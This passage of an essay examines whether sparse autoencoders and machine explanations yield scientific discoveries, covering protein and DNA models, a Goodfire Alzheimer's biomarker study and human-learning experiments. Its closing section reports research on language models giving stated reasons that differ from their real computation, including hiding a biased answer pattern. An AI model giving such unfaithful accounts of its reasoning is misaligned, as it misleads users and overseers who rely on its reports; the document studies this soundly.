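In the best layer of ESM-2, Simon and Zou matched 2,548 SAE features to Swiss-Prot labels, compared with 46 of the model's own units. The features covered 143 concepts and the units 15. Part of this difference arises because the SAE has 32 times as many features as the layer has units. The proportions that matched were closer, at 25 per cent of features and 14 per cent of units. However, the same number of features from a model with shuffled weights matched none of the concepts, so the matches do depend on what ESM-2 learned.

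All these matches are rediscoveries, because Swiss-Prot already contained the concepts. SAE features that seemed to be wrong were more useful, because they helped Simon and Zou find labels that were missing from Swiss-Prot but that biologists had recorded in other databases. One feature marks an amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. Every protein that activated it strongly had the Nudix label except one, and another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif in that protein too. A second feature led to missing labels for a group of protein-cutting enzymes, which other databases also confirm.

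Simon and Zou also proposed binding sites that no database had marked. One feature activates beside the known binding sites of a bacterial enzyme that attaches sugars to other molecules. It also activates in similar enzymes whose binding sites are unlabeled, and they suggested that those sites lie in the same place relative to the activations. They say these proposals need further validation.

In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025), Adams, Bai and colleagues used the features of an SAE on ESM-2 to predict properties of whole proteins, such as whether a protein withstands heat and where in the cell it ends up. This recovered sequence patterns that biologists already knew were important. The researchers offer predictive features with no known role as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. Such features are better candidates than ones that merely lack a label, because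 the property they predict gives researchers something to test. If a feature reflects a cause of heat tolerance, changing the amino acids on which it activates should change the protein's heat tolerance.

Biologists could use new patterns of this kind. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database held only about 350 short motifs in 2025, because finding one by experiment takes so much work. Protein engineers can also use features without fully understanding them. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* describes strengthening or suppressing chosen features while a model generates enzymes. This raised the enzymes' predicted activity, though only laboratory measurements can show whether they work better.

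### A feature for viral DNA in Evo 2

Evo 2 is the Arc Institute's DNA model, trained on genomes from all the domains of life. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for studying models' internals, trained an SAE on it. According to Goodfire's *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, the features span the sequence, structure and function of DNA, and the model's activations also reflect how species are related on the tree of life. Biologists already knew these relationships, so finding them in Evo 2 suggests that the model learned real biology but is not a discovery about evolution.

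Feature 19,746 activates on prophages, stretches of DNA that a virus has inserted into a bacterium's genome. It also activates on spacers, the short pieces of viral DNA that many bacteria store as part of their CRISPR defences. This suggests that the feature tracks whether DNA came from a virus.

*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested Evo 2's prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. Detection was scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both false alarms and missed prophages and is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. The feature marked prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy in others, and its average score was 0.636. A classifier trained on labelled examples, using Evo 2's activations, scored 0.680. The best conventional tool, which does not use Evo 2, scored about 0.79.

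Someone who wants to find prophages is therefore better off without Evo 2. A single feature did come close to the classifier's performance, even though neither Evo 2 nor the SAE was given any labels. But people needed known prophages to pick this feature out of thousands, and nobody could have picked one out this way for a kind of DNA that biologists had never described.

The same study gives an idea of how much work it takes to check candidates. The DNA models that Lindsey and colleagues tested, most without an SAE, flagged 305 regions outside the verified prophages. The researchers reviewed every region by hand, looking for viral genes such as those that build the head and tail. They judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 to be possible ones. Most of the others had only a weak viral signal or seemed to be other kinds of mobile DNA.

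The table sorts these results by how far anyone has checked them.

| Claim | Status | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|
| 143 protein concepts in ESM-2 (Simon and Zou) | Known biology | Swiss-Prot labels |
| Missing labels for two protein families (Simon and Zou) | Gap in one database | Entries in other databases |
| Binding sites in bacterial enzymes (Simon and Zou) | Proposed | Still to be validated |
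| Patterns behind heat tolerance (Adams and colleagues) | Partly known, partly proposed | Earlier research for the known ones |
| Prophage feature in Evo 2 (Lindsey and colleagues) | Known kind of DNA | 386 verified prophages |

These checks all use existing knowledge. By contrast, Tomaz da Silva and colleagues found four RNA structures by swapping letters in a model's input, and all four passed a chemical test in living bacteria.

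### How Goodfire looked for a sign of Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026 Goodfire and Prima Mente, a company that develops blood tests, published a study of Alzheimer's disease. On its website Goodfire calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

The blood test relies on DNA from dead cells. In a living cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes. About 147 letters wrap around each spool, and a short linking stretch brings the total to about 167. After a cell dies, enzymes cut the DNA mostly between the spools, so many of the fragments in the blood are about that length. The DNA also carries methyl groups, chemical marks whose pattern differs between cell types, so researchers can use them to estimate which tissue a fragment came from.

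Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on DNA letters and methyl marks. In the preprint *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, the company presents this model and two smaller versions, and applies them to Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes a classifier that combines Pleiades's activations for the DNA fragments from each region of the genome, then combines the regions into one prediction per person. Prima Mente trained the classifier on blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. The patients and healthy people were similar in age and sex. The test set was 25 people from a different group, OPTIMA.

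Goodfire fitted probes to Pleiades's last layer and found that the layer accurately represents a fragment's length and methylation. The probes could not show which of these the classifier used, so Goodfire trained an SAE on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier work on Alzheimer's had focused on it.

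Goodfire also reduced the activations to three dimensions, where fragments of increasing length follow a U-shaped curve. It measured how sharply the curve bends, on the theory that the model represents some lengths more precisely than others. Lengths of 147 and 167 letters stood out. But Goodfire describes 167 as a point of minimum curvature in one place and as a peak in another, so it is hard to know what the bend means.

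Finally, the researchers built a simple model that a person can read. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments shorter than 147 letters, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measures. For each person, they replaced the values with ranks, so that a measure shows whether fragments in one region are short compared with those in the same person's other regions. They drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept the measures that their selection method chose in at least 90 of the resamples. The model's prediction is a weighted sum of the 11 measures that remained.

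### How accurate was the simple model?

Goodfire reports accuracy as AUROC, which studies of the retina call AUC. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. The researchers applied the same selection method to measures of methylation and to estimates of which cells the DNA came from.

| Measures in the model | AUROC on the 25 test subjects | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
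| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

These intervals are wide because the test set is small. If it contained 12 patients and 13 healthy people, there would be 156 pairs of one patient and one healthy person. An AUROC of 0.78 would mean the model gave the patient the higher score in about 122 pairs, and 0.55 would mean about 86. Each patient would belong to 13 pairs, so scoring one patient below every healthy person instead of above them all would lower the AUROC by about 0.08.

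The intervals for fragment length and methylation overlap between 0.56 and 0.79. Overlap alone doesn't prove that the two models are equally good, but a direct comparison is also inconclusive. Judging by the widths of the intervals, the difference of 0.23 has a standard error of about 0.16 if the two models' errors are independent. That makes the difference about 1.4 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of two. Both models scored the same people, which probably reduces the standard error somewhat, but the correlation between their results would have to be about 0.5 for the difference to reach that threshold. Fragment length alone probably does better than guessing, but the evidence that it beats methylation is much weaker.

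With 2,478 candidate measures and only 81 people, some measures will separate the groups by chance. If none were connected with Alzheimer's, about 25 would still pass a test at the 1 per cent level. The 100 resamples do little to prevent this, because they all draw on the same 81 people, and a coincidence among those people tends to appear in every resample. The main evidence is therefore the test on the second group, which had 25 people.

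Goodfire also tested its final model on people with Parkinson's disease, where the AUROC was 0.51, close to chance. It takes this as a sign that the model responds specifically to Alzheimer's rather than to brain disease in general. But the result would be the same if the model failed on samples from another laboratory. Testing Alzheimer's and Parkinson's samples from the same laboratory would distinguish the two explanations.

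### A major finding or a way to choose hypotheses?

Goodfire claims less in the study than on its website. It describes the work as an early proof of concept whose contribution is "hypothesis triage", or using a model to decide which ideas to test first. It acknowledges that the sample is small and narrow. It also says that the model's internals show what drives its predictions, but not whether this reflects biology or an artifact of data collection.

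Such accidents are a danger with fragment length. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the collection tube, the delay before processing, and repeated freezing and thawing among the things that can alter the fragments. The share of short fragments also rises within half an hour of eating. If patients and healthy people gave blood under different conditions, a model could learn to detect those conditions instead of the disease. Ranking the regions within each person removes any change that affects all regions equally, but some changes may affect certain regions more than others.

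Liu and colleagues also note that DNA with fewer methyl marks tends to form shorter fragments. Goodfire chose its 354 regions because their methylation differs between cell types, so fragment length in those regions could be partly an indirect measure of methylation. This probably isn't the full explanation, because methylation alone gave poor results. Researchers could test it by comparing fragment length in patients and healthy people whose fragments have the same methylation.

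Goodfire said that validation in larger groups was under way. The trade publication GEN reports that Prima Mente is also running a clinical study of Pleiades at 15 sites in the UK. If the true advantage over methylation is 0.23, a test set of about 100 people would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, assuming that errors shrink with sample size in the usual way. An advantage of 0.10 would require about 500 people for the same chance of detection.

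### Earlier work on fragment length

Researchers had studied fragment length in disease long before Pleiades. It was first used as a marker for cancer more than 25 years ago, according to *Fragmentation signatures in cancer patients resemble those of patients with vascular or autoimmune diseases* (2025). In that paper, Curtis, Liu and colleagues examined blood from 882 people and found that several non-cancerous diseases, including blood clots and lupus, produce fragment patterns very similar to those of advanced cancer. The patterns were closely related to signs of inflammation. If inflammation also changes the fragments in Alzheimer's, a test based on them could mistake other illnesses for Alzheimer's.

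Goodfire cites the research on cancer and claims only that the systematic use of fragment patterns in Alzheimer's is new. Researchers had already measured these patterns in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), another disease that destroys nerve cells. *Cell-free DNA fragmentation signatures for disease state prediction in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, a 2024 UCLA poster by Heuer, Hsu and colleagues, compared ALS patients with healthy people using 192 samples from two separate cohorts. Patients had shorter fragments on average in both cohorts, although the evidence was weaker in the second (p = 0.047).

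A review by Liu and colleagues, published four months before Goodfire's study, describes an exploratory study of Alzheimer's. Patients had about as much DNA in their blood as healthy people of similar age, but significantly less of it was in fragments of about 166 and 500 letters, the lengths corresponding to one and three nucleosomes. Anyone who followed the field could therefore have come across the idea that Alzheimer's might alter DNA fragments in the blood.

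Earlier measurements were mixed. Macías, Alba-Linares and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease*, measured fragments directly in 35 patients and 35 healthy people. The median lengths were 167 and 165 letters, which was not a significant difference. They also compared methylation across the genome and found no single position that differed significantly after they corrected for the number of tests. The methylation result is consistent with methylation's poor performance in Goodfire's test.

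The finding about median length does not contradict Goodfire's model. Because the model uses ranks within each person, it would give the same prediction if all of a patient's fragments became shorter by the same proportion. It relies on fragments in certain regions being short or long compared with fragments elsewhere. This pattern is more specific than patients having short fragments, and earlier research had not tested it. The SAE only pointed to length, and the researchers then chose the regions, the seven measures and the ranking.

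Other researchers have reached similar conclusions from larger samples by analysing fragments directly. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, an undated study of 1,446 people, reports that fragment patterns detected Alzheimer's in a group of 645. The study supports the general idea but did not test Goodfire's 11 measures. In 2026 another team examined 1,576 people and built a test for early liver disease from fragment patterns. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Based Liquid Biopsy May Detect Liver Fibrosis, Cirrhosis and Chronic Disease Signals* (2026), the team also saw signals of neurodegenerative disease but had too few patients to build a test for it.

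### Could the classifier's outputs have pointed to fragment length?

In this case, someone who could only query the classifier could have found the same thing fairly directly, although Goodfire says its methods lead to "results that do not surface from outputs alone". She could trim the fragments to a common length, keep the methyl marks on the remaining letters, and see whether patients still receive higher scores. She could then restore the fragments and shuffle the methyl marks. If trimming ruins the predictions and shuffling hardly changes them, the classifier depends mainly on length.

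Trimming also removes letters and changes the ends of the fragments, so she would need a control, such as scrambling the same letters without removing them. The queries would also take a lot of computing, because the 81 people supplied more than 30 billion fragments and even the selected regions contain many. But she would need only a handful of experiments, and could run them on a sample of the fragments. Goodfire had to train an SAE and calculate gradients for the classifier, which is computationally demanding too.

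Goodfire found nine features that correlate with length, but they might represent something else that varies with it, such as the kind of cell that died. An experiment that changed the length directly would give better evidence of whether length itself matters to the classifier.

Someone without access to the model's internals would first have to think of testing fragment length. Goodfire's researchers had already included it among the properties for their probes before they trained the SAE. An SAE has the greatest advantage when nobody has thought of the right property, but here the researchers say it led them to prioritize one already on their list, which is what Goodfire means by triage.

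A scientist with the blood data could also have discovered the value of fragment length without Pleiades or any other neural network. The final model uses only measurements of the fragments, and Goodfire tested methylation and cell types in the same way. Adding fragment length as a third set would have shown that it scored better. This would not have explained how Pleiades works, but a doctor has little need to know that. From Goodfire's description, the simple model seems to have been trained on the patients' diagnoses rather than on Pleiades's predictions, so its accuracy is also weak evidence that the two work alike.

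### Comparing SAEs with other ways to generate hypotheses

Goodfire compared measurements but not ways of finding them. To learn whether SAEs help, researchers can give several methods the same data and count how many of each method's hypotheses hold up in new cases. In 2025 Rajiv Movva, Kenny Peng and colleagues did this for text with HypotheSAEs, a method that looks for properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as which of two headlines for the same article attracts more clicks.

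An embedding model first turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and an SAE converts these lists into features. The researchers keep the features that best predict the outcome. A language model then reads texts with high and low values of each feature and describes how they differ, for example that some headlines mention surprise. Each description is a hypothesis, which the researchers test on new texts. A language model judges which of these texts fit the description, and the researchers check whether those texts have the predicted outcome.

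In several of the competing methods, a language model reads examples and proposes hypotheses directly. On headlines, restaurant reviews and US congressional speeches, HypotheSAEs produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses as the competing methods. It also needed only a tenth to a hundredth of the computing of recent methods based on language models. One likely reason is that a language model can read only a limited number of examples at a time, whereas the SAE summarises the whole collection before the language model reads anything.

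This is good evidence that SAEs can make the search for hypotheses more efficient, but weaker evidence for reading a superhuman system's internals. Companies sell embeddings without releasing weights, so an embedding counts as an output. The embedding model also isn't an expert on headlines. The information about which headlines attract clicks comes from readers, and the SAE helps researchers sort the texts. In Goodfire's study, by contrast, the SAE had to reveal what a trained classifier had learned about a disease.

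Movva, Peng and colleagues have since argued that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. Lindsey and colleagues' results for Evo 2 fit the claim about known concepts, because the conventional tool was better at detecting prophages, which were already known. Researchers could use Pleiades to test the claim about unknown concepts in biology. One team would have access to the model's internals, another could only query the classifier with altered fragments, and a third would have only the blood data. Each team would have the same computing and working time, and would name its ten best hypotheses before anyone tested them in a new group of patients.

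## Explanations instead of bare answers: controlled experiments and models that state their reasons

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had to work out the reasons for those moves themselves. To test whether reasons help, several research groups have given some people a system's answers or examples and others its rule or reasons. Most of these experiments tested beginners and used systems simple enough for people to read.

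### A learned rule compared with examples

In 2018 Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues published the first experiment designed to show that a program could meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion by improving people's own performance. Their program used inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples and background facts.

The researchers disguised the relation "grandparent of" as invented chemistry. Participants had to predict whether two substances had a certain property, which they had if a third substance connected them through either of two relations, much as a parent connects a grandparent and a grandchild. The participants were 43 cognitive science students in Osnabrück who knew logic and programming. Of these, 22 tried to work out the rule from examples and answered seven test questions, then read the program's rule and answered seven similar questions.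 The other 21 did an unrelated task before reading the rule and answering the questions.

Only one student worked out the rule from the examples, and the researchers left that student out of the scores.

| What the students had seen | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Examples only | 1.76 |
| Examples, then the program's rule (same students) | 5.24 |
| The program's rule only | 4.33 |

The group that saw only examples and the separate group that saw only the rule differed by 2.6 points. The standard error is about 0.7, judging by the published standard deviations, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the rule defined the correct answers, so students who read it only had to apply it. The experiment shows that people can use a machine's rule that they failed to find themselves. It can't show whether they understood why the rule holds, because the chemistry was invented and the rule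 has no underlying reason. The students also didn't need access to the program's internals, since this kind of program outputs its rule.

In a companion experiment, 78 students read rules for family relations and said what each rule meant. Students who correctly named the rule for "ancestor" scored 5.75 out of 7 on questions about it, compared with 3.08 for those who named it wrongly. Recognising the idea may have helped them answer, or the same students may have been better at both tasks. If recognition helps, people will find AlphaZero's unnamed concepts harder to use than familiar ideas of the same complexity.

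### When a correct explanation makes people worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) reported in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that a correct rule can also harm performance. They used the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. The nine squares become territories on three islands, and each territory has one or more resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

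Their program learned rules for winning in one, two or three of the player's own moves. The rules use pairs, which are two marks in a line whose third square is empty. To win in two moves, a player makes a move that leaves her with two pairs and the opponent with none, because the opponent can block only one. To win in three, she first makes a single pair, which the opponent has to block, and can then use the two-move rule.

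The researchers recruited 90 people online and analysed the 58 whose initial scores were close to the average, 29 in each group. Everyone practised on nine positions and learned which moves were right. One group also saw explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers had translated from the program's rules. Afterwards this group did better than the other on two-move wins (p = 0.028) but not on one-move wins. Its scores on three-move wins fell after the explanations (p = 0.005).

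Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with what they call a cognitive window. A rule does not help if applying it takes as much mental work as solving the problem directly, as with one-move wins. It does harm if it is too complex for people to take in, because they remember only part of it. They measure complexity by the number of possible rules a learner would have to search through:

B = mⁿ p^((1 + j)n)

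Here n is the number of clauses in the rule, m the number of templates a clause can follow, j the largest number of conditions in a template, and p the number of basic concepts. With the study's values of m = 4, j = 2 and p = 2, two clauses give 1,024 possibilities, four give about a million, and the seven clauses of the three-move rule give about 34 billion.

The researchers estimated people's limits from how much of the strategy participants could write down, which was about two clauses for the online group and four for a small group of students. Because the limits and the test scores came from the same experiment, the results suggest the theory is right but don't test it independently. The evidence for harm is also weak, since it comes mainly from one group of 29 people, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect. Still, learning half of a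 complicated rule could plausibly be worse than learning none of it, because the partial rule can replace a rough method that was working.

Teachers can reduce this problem by dividing a difficult rule into steps. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) reports that people understood more when they studied concepts in order of increasing complexity. The three-move rule suits this approach because it contains the two-move rule.

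### Explanations written by language models

In these studies, people turned the learned rules into explanations by hand. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tested whether language models could do this work. Their participants had to find a faulty gate in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative first test. If p is the smaller share of the suspected gates that a test separates from the rest, the test provides

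H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four provides 1 bit, while one that separates a single gate provides only 0.54. The lesson is therefore to halve the number of suspects. The researchers also tested participants on blocked water pipes and on finding a number in an ordered list, which require the same strategy.

Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned from practice with feedback, 62 also read explanations generated by language models, and 42 read short ones written by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). Yet other language models rated such generated explanations above the handwritten templates that had helped people in earlier studies. Their ratings favored depth and detail, which may have made the explanations harder to use.

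The short expert explanations seemed to help some people. Among the 56 participants who did best on their first question, those who read the explanations beat those who only practised on the circuit task (p = 0.046). The researchers looked for this effect after finding no overall difference, and each group had only about 19 of these participants, so the effect needs to be tested in a new trial. The language models date from early 2025 and newer ones may explain better, but this trial gives a reason not to rely on another model's opinion of whether they do.

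### Reasons for a chess engine's moves

Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, tested explanations from a system far stronger than any human. They divided 60 non-expert chess players into four groups. On each of three days, each player tried to win nine simple endgames against Stockfish. The players had help only in the middle three games, so the researchers could use the other six to measure their learning.

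- **No help:** players simply practised.
- **Hints:** the screen highlighted Stockfish's best move.
- **Engine reasons:** players also read a reason based on the terms of Stockfish's evaluation, such as the mobility of the pieces or danger to the king.
- **Engine and human reasons:** the reasons could also mention a capture, a check or an approaching checkmate, which the researchers had added themselves.

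Players who saw only the engine's reasons did not do significantly better than those with hints or no help. Players who saw both kinds won significantly more than either of those groups. They also chose better moves than players with no help, though not significantly better than players with hints.

In their abstract, Das and Chernova say that reasons generated from an AI's internal model can teach people. The evidence is weak, because reasons that used only the engine's own terms produced no clear gain. The two groups that read reasons did not differ significantly, so the study can't show that the human additions made the difference. A fifth group that read only the human additions would have helped test this. A beginner's book would also tell players to look for checks and captures, so an engine may not have been necessary.

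The players were poor judges of their own progress. From the second day, those given both kinds of reasons rated their improvement higher than those given only the engine's reasons did, although their results were not significantly better.

This experiment used the internals of a superhuman program, but programmers had written and named the terms in its evaluation. Das and Chernova acknowledge that their method works only for systems with this kind of evaluation. The neural network that Stockfish later adopted has no named terms to turn into sentences.

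### Choosing the most useful tip

People can remember only a little advice, so the choice of advice matters. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, looked for the one tip that would help most. Their participants managed a virtual kitchen, where they had to finish a set of orders quickly by assigning tasks to three workers of differing ability. Sometimes the best choice was to leave a worker idle until a more suitable task came up.

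The researchers trained a neural network to play the game well and compared its choices with those of earlier human players. They considered tips of the form "if condition ψ holds, take action a", and looked for the tip ρ that maximises

J(π_H ⊕ ρ)

where π_H is the way people already play, π_H ⊕ ρ is the same way of playing except that the player obeys the tip whenever it applies, and J is the expected score. Suppose players make one mistake ten times in a game and lose a second each time, and make another mistake once but lose thirty seconds. A tip based on how often people differ from the network would correct the first mistake. This method would correct the second.

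In randomised experiments, players who saw the chosen tip did significantly better than players who saw no tip or one chosen by a simpler method. One version of the game removed the chef after two rounds, so players had to give up a strategy they had just learned. Players also improved in ways the tip did not mention, which suggests they were combining it with their own experience.

The comparison with other tips makes this a stronger test than most, because it separates the value of good advice from the value of getting any advice at all. The researchers compared the network's actions with people's actions, so they needed only its outputs and didn't have to know how it computed them.

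### From readable rules to networks, and from beginners to experts

The table shows where the explanations in these experiments came from.

| Experiment | Source of the explanation | Internal access |
|---|---|---|
| Muggleton and colleagues (2018) | The rule that a program returned | Not needed |
| Ai and colleagues (2020) | Learned rules that researchers put into words and pictures | Not needed |
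| Das and Chernova | Handwritten evaluation terms, with human additions | Needed, but people had written the terms |
| Bastani and colleagues | Differences between a network's actions and people's | Not needed |
| Ai and colleagues (2025) | Learned rules that language models or experts put into words | Not needed |

None of these researchers tried to explain the activations of a neural network. A logical rule is exact and complete, so a teacher who translates it correctly loses nothing, but a concept vector or a sparse autoencoder feature comes with no such rule. Someone has to guess one from examples. If students then fail to improve, the cause could be a useless concept, a bad description or an overly complicated lesson.

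Experts' responses are harder to predict. A grandmaster sees a familiar defensive set-up as a single idea where a beginner sees several pieces and rules, so experts can probably absorb longer explanations. The 2025 trial offers weak support for this, since participants who started out stronger had better results. But experts already know most advice that fits in a sentence, such as looking for checks. The knowledge they still lack is probably more complicated and may fall outside even their cognitive window.

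### Language models as teachers

In agentic interpretability, the conversational teaching that Kim and colleagues propose, the model offers help without waiting for the right question, the explanation develops over a long conversation, and the model and student each form a picture of what the other knows. Without information about the student, the model must guess what to explain or explain everything, and long explanations did not help people in the circuit trial.

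Their examples are still hypothetical. In one, a model trained on a project's code, results and discussions suggests ideas the project's developers have overlooked. In another, researchers change a network's activations while asking the model what has changed, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain operations. This would combine internal access with explanations, and the researchers could check each answer against the change they had made.

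Conversations are hard to test because each answer depends on what the student said before, so no two students receive the same lesson. Kim and colleagues suggest partly replacing students with language models, but consider it essential to measure success at a real task. They also suggest that the teaching model write a report at the end of each conversation so that others can examine what it taught.

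One useful measure is whether students can recognise the machine's concept in new cases. For example, a chess player who has been taught one of AlphaZero's concepts could look at 40 new positions, half of which satisfy the concept's definition, and say whether each one does. A player who guesses would get 27 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time. A second test would need to check whether the player also chooses better moves, because someone can recognise a concept without knowing what to do about it.

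People have already passed simpler tests of this kind. Ludwig and Mullainathan's participants learned to predict a network's judgement of faces. *Transferable XAI* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2026) tested whether people who had learned how one AI model makes decisions could then understand a related model. For example, body weight might count equally in models of heart disease and diabetes, while chest pain counts more in the heart model. People understood the second model best when the explanation showed how its weighting of factors differed from the first model's, although this took more mental effort. They had learned to predict the models, which teaches them about disease only if the models are right.

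### What a proof can teach

Mathematics is a promising field for learning from a machine's explanations, because a proof is an explanation that people can check completely. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that mathematicians establish their claims by proof and other scientists by experiment. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes every step in a formal language, and a program checks that each one follows from the rules of logic. The check requires only the text of the proof, not knowledge of how the author found it or, if the author was a neural network, access to its activations. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what the author claims in ordinary language.

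In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 machine-written mathematical manuscripts, many with Lean proofs. If a proof passes Lean's check and its formal statement is right, mathematicians have gained at least a new fact. Whether they also gain a method depends on the kind of proof. In three-pile Nim with up to seven objects in each pile, for example, a program could prove which positions are lost for the player to move by working through all 512. That proof would pass Lean's check, but it wouldn't help a student with a pile of eight. Bouton's proof, which would also pass, establishes the same facts with binary sums and works for piles of any size.

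The manuscripts have been public for only a few days, so it is too early to tell whether mathematicians will learn methods from them. Go professionals also needed time to learn from strong programs. The best evidence would be mathematicians using an argument from one of the manuscripts to prove something else without the model's help. Counting citations of the theorems would not be enough, because a mathematician can use a theorem without understanding its proof.

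Mathematicians might still learn something from a model's internals even when its proof is complete. A proof shows why a theorem is true, but it often doesn't show how anyone thought of the decisive step. Mathematicians would like to know why an idea looked promising, and the model's activations might contain information about that. They could also look for it in outputs, by reading the model's failed attempts or asking it to solve many similar problems.

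### When a stated reason is not the real one

A prediction differs from a proof in that a person can accept the stated reason for it and still not know what the model computed. Das and Chernova draw on a distinction between explanations, which show how a system works, and rationales, which give sensible reasons in ordinary language without showing how the system works. A language model's account of its own answer may be only a rationale.

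In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of their models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed that it ended in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described adding the units and carrying the one, the method taught in schools. The internals showed how the model had done the sum, which its explanation did not, but a child who followed the explanation would still add correctly.

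Outputs can also show that a model's stated reason is false. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then often chose A on new questions where it was wrong, and they wrote plausible reasons that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. The researchers found this by changing the examples and comparing the answers, which required no access to the models' activations.

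Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on a cooperative model, and they recommend examining the internals when a model might be deceiving people. A false account of the model's computation does less harm to people trying to learn about the world if they can test the stated reason independently. For example, if a model's stated reason for identifying a retina as a man's is its longer blood vessels, doctors can measure the vessels in new photographs. If the difference is real, they can use it even if the model relied on something else.

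They would still not know why the model is more accurate than they are. If the model actually relied on the make of camera, its explanation about blood vessels would keep them from noticing.
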